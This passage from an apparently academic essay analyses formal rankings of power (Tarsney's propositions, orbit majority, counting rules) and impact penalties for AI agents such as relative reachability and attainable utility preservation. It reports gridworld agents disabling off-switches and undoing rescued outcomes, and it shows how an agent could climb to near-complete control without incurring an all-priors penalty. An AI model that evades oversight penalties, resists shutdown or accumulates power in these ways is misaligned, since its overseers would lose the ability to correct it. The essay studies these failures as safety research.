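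Tarsney therefore claims only weak convergence for permuted inclusion, in Proposition 3. In Proposition 4, he claims strict convergence for permuted interiority, which means the higher-ranked menu should be the more likely choice. The earlier counterexample showed that neither claim, as stated in the June 2025 version of the paper, holds for every permutation.

Lotteries X and Y make the test precise. Permuted inclusion ranks them equal. An agent prefers X if outcome 2 is its least favourite, and Y if outcome 2 is its favourite. If outcome 2 is in the middle, it prefers X when m is below 1/2. Leaving ties aside,

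chance of choosing X = 1/3 + 1/3 × (chance that m is below 1/2)

This equals 1/2 under independent uniform draws, but 2/3 if every agent wants a single outcome. The priors that Tarsney permits can come arbitrarily close to the second case, and he uses this approximation elsewhere in the paper.

Excluding such lopsided priors would not save the propositions, as menus A and B show. Each is a relabelled copy of the other, so permuted inclusion ranks them equal, yet an agent with a single favourite chooses A with probability 2/3 under every permutation-invariant prior. If we weaken A by adding a 1 per cent chance that the outcome is drawn at random, whatever the agent chooses, then B contains a copy of the weakened A in its interior and, by Proposition 4, should be the likelier choice. Under independent uniform draws, however, the agent still chooses the weakened A about 64 per cent of the time.

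Requiring an involution repairs both propositions. Proposition 3 then follows from the pairing argument. For Proposition 4, suppose B contains a copy of A in its interior through an involution φ, and call a goal friendly if it strictly favours B. The pairing inequalities are strict for any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes, so if such an agent's goal isn't friendly, its partner under φ is. The friendly goals and their partners therefore include every goal except indifference among all outcomes.

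With at least three outcomes, those goals form one connected region. Two open sets can't cover a connected region without overlapping, so with positive probability a goal and its partner are both friendly. The set of friendly goals and the set of their partners have equal probability and together cover all the goals. Since they also overlap with positive probability, a goal is friendly with probability above 1/2.

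Tarsney's results about survival and free information rest on ordinary inclusion and interiority, so the error doesn't affect them. But the repair makes permuted inclusion intransitive. When any permutation is allowed, the relation is transitive, because one relabelling followed by another is still a relabelling. When only involutions are allowed, X ranks equal to W and W ranks equal to Y, but X and Y can't be compared.

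### Adding up instead of counting

The reader who found the cycle also proposed avoiding it by adding up the values that each situation gives to all the members of an orbit, instead of counting how many members favour each situation. One situation then ranks at least as high as another if its total is at least as high in every orbit.

This relation is transitive because in each orbit it compares one number per situation, and "at least as large" is transitive for numbers. It can still leave pairs unranked, since different orbits may order the two situations differently, as they do with strike-out and boost.

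For optimal value, comparing totals is equivalent to checking that one menu's average is at least as high as another's under every permutation-invariant prior. This is because an orbit's total is its average times the number of members, and every permutation-invariant prior is a mixture of priors that each weight the members of one orbit equally. The comparison can use any permutation, because relabelling a menu doesn't change its total. A, B and C therefore tie, as do W, X, Y and Z. Tarsney's original permuted inclusion is a sound way to compare these totals, though it doesn't predict which menu an agent will choose.

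Letting all bounded priors vote keeps every ranking that POWER votes give and adds some new ones. None are lost because the permutation-invariant priors were already among the voters. In the Pac-Man example with a 1 per cent chance of a crash, for example, going right loses one vote but never has the lower total. The method also avoids the problem of goals written in larger numbers, because all members of an orbit use the same numbers, so tripling them triples both totals.

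The proposal includes a stronger version, which requires one situation's total to be at least n times the other's. If members that give both situations the same value are left out, this version avoids cycles but needn't be transitive for n above 1. If they are included, and A's total is at least twice B's and B's is at least three times C's, then A's is at least six times C's. Such ratios make sense for probabilities, but not for utilities in general, since adding 100 to every utility would change the ratios without changing any choice.

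Many of the published results about optimal choice already compare totals. Turner and Tadepalli score a set of options 1 if it contains a best available option and 0 if it doesn't. Two different scores always differ by 1, so the winning set's margin in votes equals the difference between the two sets' totals. These majorities can't form a cycle as long as every comparison uses the same list of available options.

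That condition matters for A, B and C. If all three menus are available, each is best for one third of the versions of any goal with a single favourite, so they tie. If C is unavailable, A is best for two thirds and B for one third. The circle came from changing the list of available menus with each comparison.

Adding up values also changes what the relation measures. Suppose A's probability of achieving outcome 2 falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Two thirds of the versions of any goal with a single favourite still favour A over B, but A's three probabilities now add up to 2.2 and B's to 2.4, so B has the higher total in every one of these orbits and the two methods rank the menus in opposite orders. Counting is right for predicting which menu a random agent will choose, while adding up fits the idea of power as an ability to achieve goals, because it accounts for how much each goal gains or loses.

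## Whether any complete ranking could do the job

Adding up values instead of counting votes removes the cycles, but strike-out and boost remain unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that if nobody knows an agent's goals, no complete ranking, meaning one that ranks every pair of situations, can guarantee that the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations.

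### The theorem and its proof

Tarsney assumes at least three outcomes and the same class of priors as in his other propositions. These priors are permutation-invariant, assign positive probability to every region of goals, and assign zero probability to complete indifference. A ranking passes his test only if its predictions hold under every such prior.

The proof uses strike-out and boost with any number of outcomes, n. In strike-out, the agent removes one outcome, which leaves each of the others with probability 1/(n − 1). In boost, the agent chooses one outcome, which gets probability 3/(n + 2), and each of the others gets 1/(n + 2). Setting n = 3 gives the pair used so far.

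An easy-to-please agent finds one outcome worthless and all the others perfect. Strike-out is worth 1 to this agent, and boost is worth less, (n + 1)/(n + 2). A hard-to-please agent finds one outcome perfect and all the others worthless. Strike-out is worth 1/(n − 1) to this agent, and boost is worth 3/(n + 2), which is more whenever n is at least 3.

A prior can treat all outcomes alike and still put almost all its probability on goals very close to the easy-to-please kind. It can spread the small remainder over all other goals, so it meets every condition. An agent whose goal is drawn from this prior will almost certainly choose strike-out. A similar prior built around hard-to-please goals makes boost almost certain. A complete ranking must place one situation at least as high as the other, yet one of these priors makes that other situation the likelier choice.

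The proof uses extreme goals for convenience, but the disagreement doesn't depend on them. If a goal's utilities run from 0 to 1 and add up to S, strike-out is worth S/(n − 1) and boost is worth (S + 2)/(n + 2). Strike-out is therefore better exactly when

S/(n − 1) > 2/3

The left side is the average utility of all the outcomes except the worst. With three outcomes, the inequality becomes the familiar condition that m exceeds 1/3. Independent uniform draws make strike-out the more likely choice, but raising those draws to the fourth power makes boost more likely. Both of these fairly ordinary priors meet Tarsney's conditions, so together they prove the theorem for three outcomes.

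Even a single rule for choosing the prior can give different answers as the number of outcomes grows. The last column below uses independent uniform draws.

| Outcomes | Easy to please: strike-out, boost | Hard to please: strike-out, boost | Chance that strike-out is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.60 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.00, 0.83 | 0.33, 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.00, 0.86 | 0.25, 0.43 | 38% |
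| 10 | 1.00, 0.92 | 0.11, 0.25 | 11% |

The index that averages the agent's best chance of bringing about each event reverses its ranking at the same point. It ranks strike-out above boost with three outcomes, ranks them equally with four, and ranks boost above strike-out with five.

### What the theorem depends on

With only two outcomes, a complete ranking can pass the test. A menu is a range of probabilities for outcome 1, and each agent wants either the top or the bottom of the range. By symmetry, the two preferences are equally likely. If one menu's range contains another's, more agents prefer the first. If each range extends further at one end, equally many agents prefer each menu. These two cases cover every pair of menus.

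When there are three or more outcomes, the theorem rules out every complete relation, including those with cycles. Giving up transitivity doesn't help because the contradiction already arises within a single pair.

The answer depends mostly on the requirement that a ranking predict correctly under every permitted prior. One could permit fewer priors, such as only those that make every goal exactly as likely as its reverse, in which each utility u becomes 1 − u. Reversal turns easy-to-please goals into hard-to-please ones, and with three outcomes this restriction makes m and 1 − m equally likely. The probability that m exceeds 1/3 is then at least one half, so a ranking can safely place strike-out at least as high as boost.

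Other pairs remain unranked. Suppose one agent can use either strike-out or boost, whichever suits its goal, and a second can assign the probabilities 0.58, 0.38 and 0.04 to the three outcomes in any order. The second agent is better off when m is between 1/9 and 2/3, and the first is better off outside that range. A prior that satisfies the new condition can put nearly all its probability near m = 1/2, or divide it between goals near m = 0 and m = 1. These two priors give opposite predictions. Tarsney makes the related point that agents whose utilities cluster around one value want different kinds of control from agents whose utilities cluster near 0 and 1.

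### Where counting options is enough

The theorem also depends on some options having uncertain outcomes. If every option on a menu guarantees a single outcome, Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule is a complete ranking that passes Tarsney's test.

Three certain outcomes make seven non-empty menus and 21 pairs of menus. Inclusion ranks 12 of these pairs. The other nine are three pairs of single-outcome menus, three pairs of two-outcome menus, and three pairs in which one menu contains exactly what the other lacks. Orbit majority ranks all 21. Menus of the same size tie, because an involution can swap the outcomes that only one of them contains. A larger menu ranks at least as high as a smaller one because it contains a copy of it. It ranks strictly higher when all the utilities differ, because the favourite is more likely to be among the outcomes found only in the larger menu than among those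 found only in the smaller one. The same argument works for any number of outcomes, so orbit majority and counting always agree here.

Foster explains how completeness follows from Pattanaik and Xu's conditions, although they never assume it. For example, {1} and {2} give equal freedom because each has one option, and {2, 3} gives more than {2}. By transitivity, {2, 3} gives more than {1}, even though inclusion doesn't rank that pair.

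Random preferences lead to the same rule. Basteck and Lojkine prove that if every strict preference order is equally likely, a menu with more options gives the agent a better distribution of results, measured by how highly it ranks what it gets. With three outcomes, the average rank, where 1 is best, is 2 from a menu of one, 4/3 from a menu of two and 1 from a menu of all three. They also respond to Pattanaik and Xu's example against their own result, in which someone who can already travel in a blue car gains a red one. Basteck and Lojkine count two outcomes separately only if the agent prefers one to the other under at least one possible preference. This removes duplicates that nobody could care about, but the red car still counts as a separate option if even one possible preference favours one colour over the other.

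When counting is not available, the share of menu pairs that can be ranked depends on how many preferences must agree and how many options there are. Kamala's four films make 15 menus, which form 105 pairs. Inclusion ranks 50 of these pairs, agreement between her two opposite preferences ranks 78 (including ties), and either preference alone ranks all 105. Inclusion ranks a smaller share of pairs as options are added.

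| Certain outcomes | Pairs of menus | Share that inclusion ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 57% |
| 5 | 465 | 39% |
| 10 | 522,753 | 11% |
| 20 | about 550 billion | 0.6% |

Someone who knows the agent's preference can rank most of the pairs of menus that inclusion leaves unranked, even if they also care about the number of options. Foster considers five options in a known order of preference, for which inclusion leaves 61 per cent of pairs unranked. Foster's rule ranks one menu above another only if it has at least as many options and its best option is at least as good, and leaves about 10 per cent unranked. A stricter rule of Sen's also compares the second-best options, the third-best and so on, and leaves about 15 per cent unranked.

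A single coin toss can make counting and orbit majority disagree. Suppose one option is a toss between outcomes 1 and 2, and the other is outcome 3 for certain. Of the three goals that value only one outcome, two favour the toss. Of the three that reject one outcome and value the others equally, two favour outcome 3. Orbit majority therefore doesn't rank the pair, while counting ties them at one option each. Counting would also tie strike-out and boost, at three lotteries each, however many slips boost allowed. The irregular chance events that Turner and colleagues list as a limit can also remove rankings, as the possible crash in Pac-Man did.

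### What a defender of a single number can answer

Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles alone will either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. Someone who wants a single number can accept the failure to predict, because a ranking of power need not predict the choices of every population of agents. People sometimes choose a situation that gives them less power because they like what it offers.

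The coin toss supports this reply. Neither the toss nor the certain outcome leaves the agent anything to decide, so it seems natural to say that both give it no power. Yet no ranking of the two, including a tie, predicts which one an agent will choose. Tarsney's test therefore counts against a ranking for failing to predict which of two fixed prospects an agent prefers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes a similar distinction, requiring a measure of power to track an agent's ability to change outcomes rather than its luck in having good ones available.

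The reply works less well for strike-out and boost, because both offer real control, and agents disagree about which kind is more useful. A defender can still choose one goal prior and calculate which situation an agent with a goal drawn from it is more likely to prefer. But such comparisons may form a cycle, and POWER may rank the situation the agent is less likely to prefer higher than the other.

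According to Thorstad, the argument that AI systems will seek dangerous amounts of power relies on a strong claim about what agents with many different goals will pursue. A score that measures control without predicting choices doesn't directly support that claim, but it could still show how much control a system has gained or a person has lost.

The economist Kenneth Arrow wanted a complete ordering because, as Foster quotes him, a concept of freedom without one has no "operational meaning". Arrow's method assigns a probability to each preference and averages the utility of the best option. When all preference orders are equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties, this average also reproduces the counting rule.

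Foster shows that options with the same average score can benefit differently from the same addition. Suppose Kamala's two moods are equally likely, and film w scores 5 in the first and −5 in the second, film y scores 0 in both, and film z scores −3 in the first and 3 in the second. Each film alone averages 0. Adding y to w raises the average to 2.5, but adding y to z raises it only to 1.5. The average leaves out which mood each film suits, and that determines how much another option would help. The order of two scores can also reverse when the prior changes, as it does for strike-out and boost.

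### The costs of leaving pairs unranked

An incomplete ranking often gives no basis for predicting behaviour, because most real choices open some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be worrying enough. But when strike-out and boost are unranked, the chance that an agent chooses strike-out can be anything strictly between 0 and 1 under his conditions.

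Evaluators face a different problem because they often want to know how much power somebody has lost. Oberman studies an AI system that can only advise a person, who follows a growing share of its advice. The paper first compares power by inclusion, which may leave a rich but housebound person and a poor but mobile one unranked. If the system can recommend anything the person could do anyway, following more of its advice never raises the value that the person can guarantee, whatever the utility function. This conclusion needs no prior and holds for every measure that is consistent with inclusion. But to measure the size of the loss, Oberman has to use a single utility function, the person's original one.

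A threshold needs a reference point but not always a number. An evaluator could require that a person never have less power than the untouched draw gives. Strike-out and boost both pass, since each is better than the draw for every goal. If strike-out were the minimum, though, even boost with a thousand slips would fail, because it is slightly worse than strike-out for goals with m close to 1.

Uncertain results cause a similar difficulty. A free choice of any outcome gives more power than strike-out, and strike-out gives more than the untouched draw. Now suppose an action leads to the free choice with probability p and to the draw otherwise. Its expected value is

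p + (1 − p)(1 + m)/3

Strike-out is at least as good as the action for every goal when p is at most 1/4. For any larger p below 1, some goals favour the action and others favour strike-out, so an evaluator can't rank even a 99 per cent chance of a free choice above strike-out. With a uniform prior over m, however, the average values of the draw, strike-out and the free choice are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the action ranks above strike-out whenever p exceeds 1/2.

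The order alone also gives no exchange rate between power and other aims. Moving a person from the untouched draw to strike-out raises their expected utility by (1 + m)/6, which is between 0.17 and 0.33. If an evaluator can say what such gains are worth in money, any cost below the value of a 0.17 gain is worth paying whatever the goal. For costs between the values of the two gains, the answer depends on m. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by using numbers at every stage.

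Inclusion is useful for comparisons involving several people, but it has limits. Basteck and Lojkine study procedures in which people report their preferences and nobody gains by lying. If any outcome could be a person's favourite, one procedure is at least as good for everyone and sometimes better for someone exactly when it gives everyone at least as large a menu and sometimes gives someone a larger one. This result requires no numbers. But Basteck and Lojkine note that a dictatorship also maximises freedom by this standard, since no alternative gives more to everyone, including the dictator. An evaluator who objects that the dictator has too much has to compare menus between people, which is one reason the two also count options.

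### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the gaps matter less for an agent that might gain almost complete control. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, ranks above every other situation by inclusion. Real agents will never quite have it, but Tarsney argues that near-absolute power should be nearly as attractive, because expected utilities and choice probabilities both change continuously as a menu changes.

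The ranking doesn't carry over to near-absolute power. Boost with a thousand slips comes close to absolute power, but each outcome the agent doesn't choose keeps a probability of 1/1003. Its menu therefore contains another menu only if every lottery in the other menu gives each outcome at least that probability. The untouched draw and the original boost meet this condition, but strike-out doesn't. Near-absolute power can therefore remain unranked against any situation in which the agent can rule out an outcome completely.

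Tarsney's argument is correct for expected utility. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent with a thousand slips gets at least 1001/1003 whatever its goal, so it can lose at most about 0.002 compared with any alternative. If the agent could gain near-absolute power without giving anything up, very few goals could give it a strong reason to refuse.

Choice probabilities, however, can jump when a tiny change in the menu breaks ties. Suppose an agent can take either absolute power or a free choice between outcomes 1 and 2, and its utilities come from independent uniform draws. An agent whose favourite is outcome 3 takes absolute power, and the others are indifferent and toss a coin, so the probability of taking absolute power is 2/3. If the thousand slips replace absolute power, agents who favour outcome 1 or 2 strictly prefer the free choice between them, and the probability drops to about 1/3.

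The jump is smaller when the alternative offers little. If there are 100 outcomes and the alternative guarantees a free choice among only five of them, 97.5 per cent of these agents would choose absolute power over the alternative, and about 95 per cent would choose power sufficiently close to absolute. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that would otherwise have little control.

The agent's chance of success matters too. Suppose a bid for absolute power succeeds with probability p and otherwise brings about the agent's worst outcome, so the bid is worth p. An agent that would otherwise face the untouched draw makes the bid whenever p exceeds (1 + m)/3, which is true for every goal if p is above 2/3. An agent that already has strike-out makes the bid only if p exceeds (1 + m)/2. It would then accept a 75 per cent chance only if m is below 1/2, and with m = 1 it would accept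 no risky bid.

Tarsney allows for such cases by excluding agents whose prospects are already very good and bids for power with very large downsides. He expects his results to predict little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and seeking more is risky.

Absolute power for one agent does not always mean less power for others. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping that another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. They become rivals for power once they want different toppings and stop giving way.

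## Whether an agent can be steered by a ranking with gaps

A designer who worries that an AI system will gain too much power, or destroy options that people will want later, can subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does either. The penalty has to be a number, which a single power score always provides. A ranking with gaps provides no number for a move between two situations that it doesn't rank against each other, such as the move from boost to strike-out.

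### Charging for lost options

Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and the shortest path goes through a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot at each step

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state to compare the current one with, such as the robot's starting state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the robot walks round the vase, which takes little time, but it can still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

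The deviation depends on which states the agent can still reach. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the largest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get to y. The penalty, relative reachability, is

the average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

This formula counts losses and ignores gains. Since no term is negative, the penalty is zero exactly when every state is at least as reachable as from the baseline. This condition is unanimous dominance for goals of the form "reach this state", and a positive penalty measures how badly dominance fails. The equal weights affect the size of a positive penalty, but any positive weights would give zero in the same cases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, because people care about reaching some states much more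 than others.

The class of goals is narrow, as strike-out and boost show. If we count only the three final outcomes and ignore delay, the agent can reach any given outcome with probability 1/2 from strike-out and 3/5 from boost. The formula therefore assigns no penalty to giving up strike-out for boost, and a penalty of 0.1 to the opposite move. But an agent that gives up strike-out for boost loses 0.2 if its goal has m = 1. The formula leaves out this loss because it includes no goals of the form "get one of these two outcomes".

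### Charging for any change

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions unrelated to the task. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares each action with doing nothing:

penalty = the sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(action) is the value the agent could obtain for goal i if it took this action now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The agent maximises

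task reward − λ × penalty ÷ (the sum over auxiliary goals of Qᵢ(doing nothing))

where λ sets the strength and the division keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If the agent will be shut off unless it acts, disabling the off-switch doesn't reduce its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply.

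The auxiliary goals act as a prior, because the penalty depends on which ones are chosen. Suppose doing nothing leaves the agent with boost, and some action gives it strike-out instead. With the three auxiliary goals of the form "get this outcome", each changes by 0.1, and dividing their total of 0.3 by 1.8 gives a scaled penalty of 1/6. With goals of the form "get one of these two outcomes", each changes by 0.2 and the scaled penalty is 1/4. If the goals all have m = 1/3, the penalty is zero.

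Turner (2022) shows in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that when designers draw the auxiliary goals at random from a distribution, the average penalty per goal estimates the average absolute change in optimal value under that distribution. He proves that this quantity is never smaller than the change in average optimal value. For example, for the move from boost to strike-out with m uniform between 0 and 1, AUP adds the losses of 1/60 to the gains of 4/60 and gets 5/60, whereas the average score rises by 3/60.

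Comparing goal by goal catches swaps that a single score can miss. Moving from the piano room to the oven room leaves the average score unchanged if both goals are equally likely, but it changes the value of each goal by 1. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that destroys one thing and replaces it with another may have as much empowerment as before.

A designer still has to choose which goals to include. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the host asked Turner about a world full of gas, where people care about temperature and pressure but random goals might concern the position of every molecule. Turner answered that the auxiliary goals should be of the same type as the goals people would actually specify. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives a reason to care about this choice. It models an agent that learns its true objective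 only after a delay, and concludes that the agent should stay able to complete many plausible objectives, though deciding which objectives are plausible again requires a prior.

### The choice of baseline

Both methods were first tested in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The experiments showed that the baseline matters at least as much as the measure of change.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another world, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, most versions of the penalties led it to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back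 on the belt. The vase is broken in that baseline, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step.

The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment. AUP uses it, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested what happens without it in five worlds. One world had a vase, and the other four had a crate that could get stuck in a corner, a person in the agent's path, an off-switch, and a pallet on its way to a person.

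| Penalty | What the agent still did wrong |
|---|---|
| none | stuck the crate in a corner, bumped into the person, disabled the off-switch |
| relative reachability, never-acted baseline | disabled the off-switch, put the vase back |
| AUP, losses only | disabled the off-switch |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | put the vase back |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | disabled the off-switch, blocked the pallet |
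| AUP, stepwise baseline, looking one step ahead | disabled the off-switch |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, looking nine steps ahead | nothing |

The default was 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. The goals contained no information about crates, which supports the idea that preserving some abilities tends to preserve others.

The one-step version failed because it penalized changes with delayed effects too lightly. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth only 1 more than waiting one step, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. With γ = 0.996, the penalty is 1, although the agent avoids a loss of 250. Comparing the outcomes if the agent does nothing for several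 steps afterwards corrects this.

The AXRP interview describes another failure of the stepwise baseline. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door counts as a change and the agent is penalized for it. Turner knew of no clean way to exclude such cases while keeping the benefits of the baseline. The interview attributes the example to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which uses a baseline policy to represent what happens by default and leaves the choice of that policy to future work.

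### Later penalties

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which disturbances can spread chaotically. It used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network learned from random exploration. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans judged the early results promising for some types of side effect but found important problems still open.

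Turner had become less hopeful about using AUP to restrain very capable systems. In the interview, he said he expected competing companies to keep weakening the penalty, and he doubted that this kind of reward maximisation offers a clean way to stop an AI system from taking power.

The penalties that followed differ in what they measure, but each produces a single number:

- Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure one agent's power over another by how much it could reduce the other's total reward with one hostile action. In one of their games, an agent can earn 3 while giving its partner the power to take all of it away, or earn a safe 2. If the penalty has weight λ, the first choice is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent plays safe when λ exceeds 1/3.
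- *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) builds on this measure and combines it with the value of the task.
- *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages the losses across several value functions, using the stepwise baseline.
- Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, averages the absolute changes in a set of auxiliary utilities. The result ranks fourth in a list of five priorities, above the task but below deference to humans, access to the off-switch and honesty.
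- Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's sum but replace the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers.

Heitzig and Potham's objective for human power is also a single number. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task penalty instead protect the agent's own options. Turner explained this choice in the interview by saying that an agent's possible actions are easier to specify than a human's. He thought that protecting the agent's abilities would partly protect human interests as long as people could still correct the agent.

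### Two penalties from a set of priors

No published penalty seems to use a set of priors and leave some pairs of situations unranked, so the two below are proposals. Both penalize only gains in power, since the worry is that an agent will accumulate it.

- **The all-priors charge** applies only to gains that hold under every prior in the set. It equals the smallest gain in average optimal value under any of those priors, or zero if that figure is negative.
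- **The any-prior charge** applies to gains that hold under at least one prior. It equals the largest gain under any prior in the set, or zero if no prior shows a gain.

Suppose the set contains every prior under which m has a mean between 0.2 and 0.6. The change in average score from boost to strike-out then ranges from −0.04 to 0.08, so the all-priors charge is 0 and the any-prior charge is 0.08.

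We can now add an improved boost, which gives the chosen outcome a probability of 0.64 and each of the others 0.18. It is worth 0.64 + 0.18m, which is 0.04 − 0.02m more than ordinary boost, so it is better for every goal. It is better than strike-out when m is below 7/16 and worse when m is above 7/16.

| Move | Change at mean 0.2 | Change at mean 0.6 | All-priors charge | Any-prior charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
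| boost to improved boost | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| boost to strike-out | −0.040 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| strike-out to improved boost | 0.076 | −0.052 | 0 | 0.076 |

The all-priors charge is 0.028 for an agent that goes straight from boost to improved boost, and zero for an agent that gets there through strike-out.

### How far an agent can climb for free

The saving in this example is small, but the agent can repeat the trick. Suppose other situations are available in which it can assign three fixed probabilities to the outcomes in any order. From boost, it moves to one with the probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The average score rises by 0.10 at a mean of 0.6 and stays the same at a mean of 0.2, so the all-priors charge is zero. It then moves to one with the probabilities 0.743, 0.129 and 0.129, where the score rises at a mean of 0.2 and stays the same at a mean of 0.6. This move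 is free too. (With slightly smaller steps, each move would be between unranked situations.)

Each such pair of moves reduces the agent's chance of missing its favourite outcome by 5/14, or about 36 per cent. After twenty moves, the agent has paid nothing and can get its favourite outcome with probability 0.995. A free choice of any outcome still ranks above every other situation, so the last step to it has a price, but that price is now about 0.003, compared with 0.28 for going there directly from boost.

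This happens because the smallest gains on the separate steps can total less than the smallest gain over the whole path. Under one prior the first move may bring no gain, and under another the second may bring none, even though the two moves together bring a gain under every prior. With a single prior, changes add up exactly, so the penalties for gains along a path can't total less than the overall gain. The any-prior penalty also avoids the problem, since the largest gains on the separate steps add up to at least the largest gain overall. Under that rule, an agent that goes from boost to improved boost through strike-out incurs a penalty of 0.156, more than four times the penalty for going directly.

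The money pump is a similar argument in decision theory against incomplete preferences. In Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, someone might swap the improved legal career for the musical one and then swap that for the ordinary legal career. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with a worse career than they started with.

In the money pump, the person with gaps in their preferences loses out, and somebody has to offer the right swaps in the right order. With the all-priors charge, the gaps are in the designer's rule, and the agent benefits from them without an outsider arranging the moves. If more power helps the agent with its task, ordinary optimisation will favour a route to it that avoids the charge wherever the environment contains one.

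### Fixed baselines and memory

One remedy is to compare every situation with the agent's starting situation. An agent that starts with boost and reaches improved boost then receives a penalty of 0.028 by either route, and one that reaches a free choice receives a penalty of 0.28. Some gains still carry no penalty, such as the move to the probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and 0, but the agent can no longer use them as steps to avoid the penalty on a larger gain.

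If an agent is penalized only for gaining power relative to its starting state, it has no reason to rescue the sushi, because it isn't penalized for losing an option. But an agent that is due to shut down could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on only preserves the power it had at the start. It would also be penalized if its owner gave it new permissions it hadn't asked for.

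Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline removes both faults and still gives one penalty for each destination. But it brings back the problem with the vase. Suppose the task is to build a machine that also makes the agent more powerful. If the agent is penalized at every step for having more power than the baseline, it may build the machine, collect the reward and then take the machine apart.

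Designers adopted the stepwise baseline to avoid such behaviour, but stepwise comparison also makes the free climb possible. A ranking with gaps therefore makes an existing trade-off between baselines harder.

One remedy from the debate about money pumps is for people with incomplete preferences to refuse any option that is worse than one they have already given up. Similarly, the penalty for entering a situation could equal that situation's largest guaranteed gain over any earlier one. The agent would then receive a penalty of 0.028 on reaching improved boost, because ordinary boost is in its history. This requires storing the history as part of the state, and it can make the penalty for a situation depend on the route. An agent that starts with strike-out receives no penalty for going directly to improved boost, but receives a penalty of 0.028 if it visits ordinary boost on the way.

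The penalty has to apply throughout, whatever the baseline. Li and Dennis illustrate why with the example of a team whose members can work separately or form an assembly line, which is faster but lets any member halt production. If the penalty applies only to power in the initial state, the members start out working separately. But once one of them behaves unexpectedly, the others no longer have a reason to limit anyone's power, so they form the assembly line and depend on the member that just failed.

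### What to do with unranked options

The two charges correspond to two default rules. The all-priors charge does not penalize a move between unranked situations, while the any-prior charge penalizes it as a gain in power.

Treating a move between unranked situations as a gain makes an agent very cautious. Going from boost to strike-out and back incurs a total penalty of 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12, even though the agent ends where it began. The penalty for going to strike-out is also more than twice the penalty for going to improved boost (0.08 against 0.036), although only improved boost is better than boost for every goal. If the designer lowers λ until the agent will make useful moves between unranked situations, undisputed gains in power are penalized even less.

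Wider sets of priors make this worse. If the set contains every prior, the penalty is 0.2 for moving from boost to strike-out and 1 for swapping the piano room for the oven room, as much as for going from no abilities to complete control. Since most real actions open some possibilities and close others, an agent would be penalized for nearly everything it did.

Experiments with other penalties show that a penalty can keep an agent from completing its task. In the 2019 gridworlds, an AUP agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every auxiliary ability, so a reward of 1 came with a penalty of λ. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case in which training with a penalty and no reward for success reduced task success to zero in every run. It recommends penalising specific, checkable actions and relying on the reward for the outcome to get the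 agent to do the task. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions recent arguments that a software tool's interface should describe the tool's effects.

A compromise is to set the penalty halfway between the smallest and largest change. This gives (−0.04 + 0.08)/2 = 0.02 for boost to strike-out and 0.012 for strike-out to improved boost. The total of 0.032 equals the penalty for moving directly from boost to improved boost, so the detour no longer avoids the penalty. But a single prior with a mean of 0.4 gives exactly the same penalties, so the compromise removes the gaps in the ranking by going back to one number. Giving more weight to the smallest change keeps some of the gaps, but it can also let the agent avoid the penalty. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, neither step of the detour is penalized.

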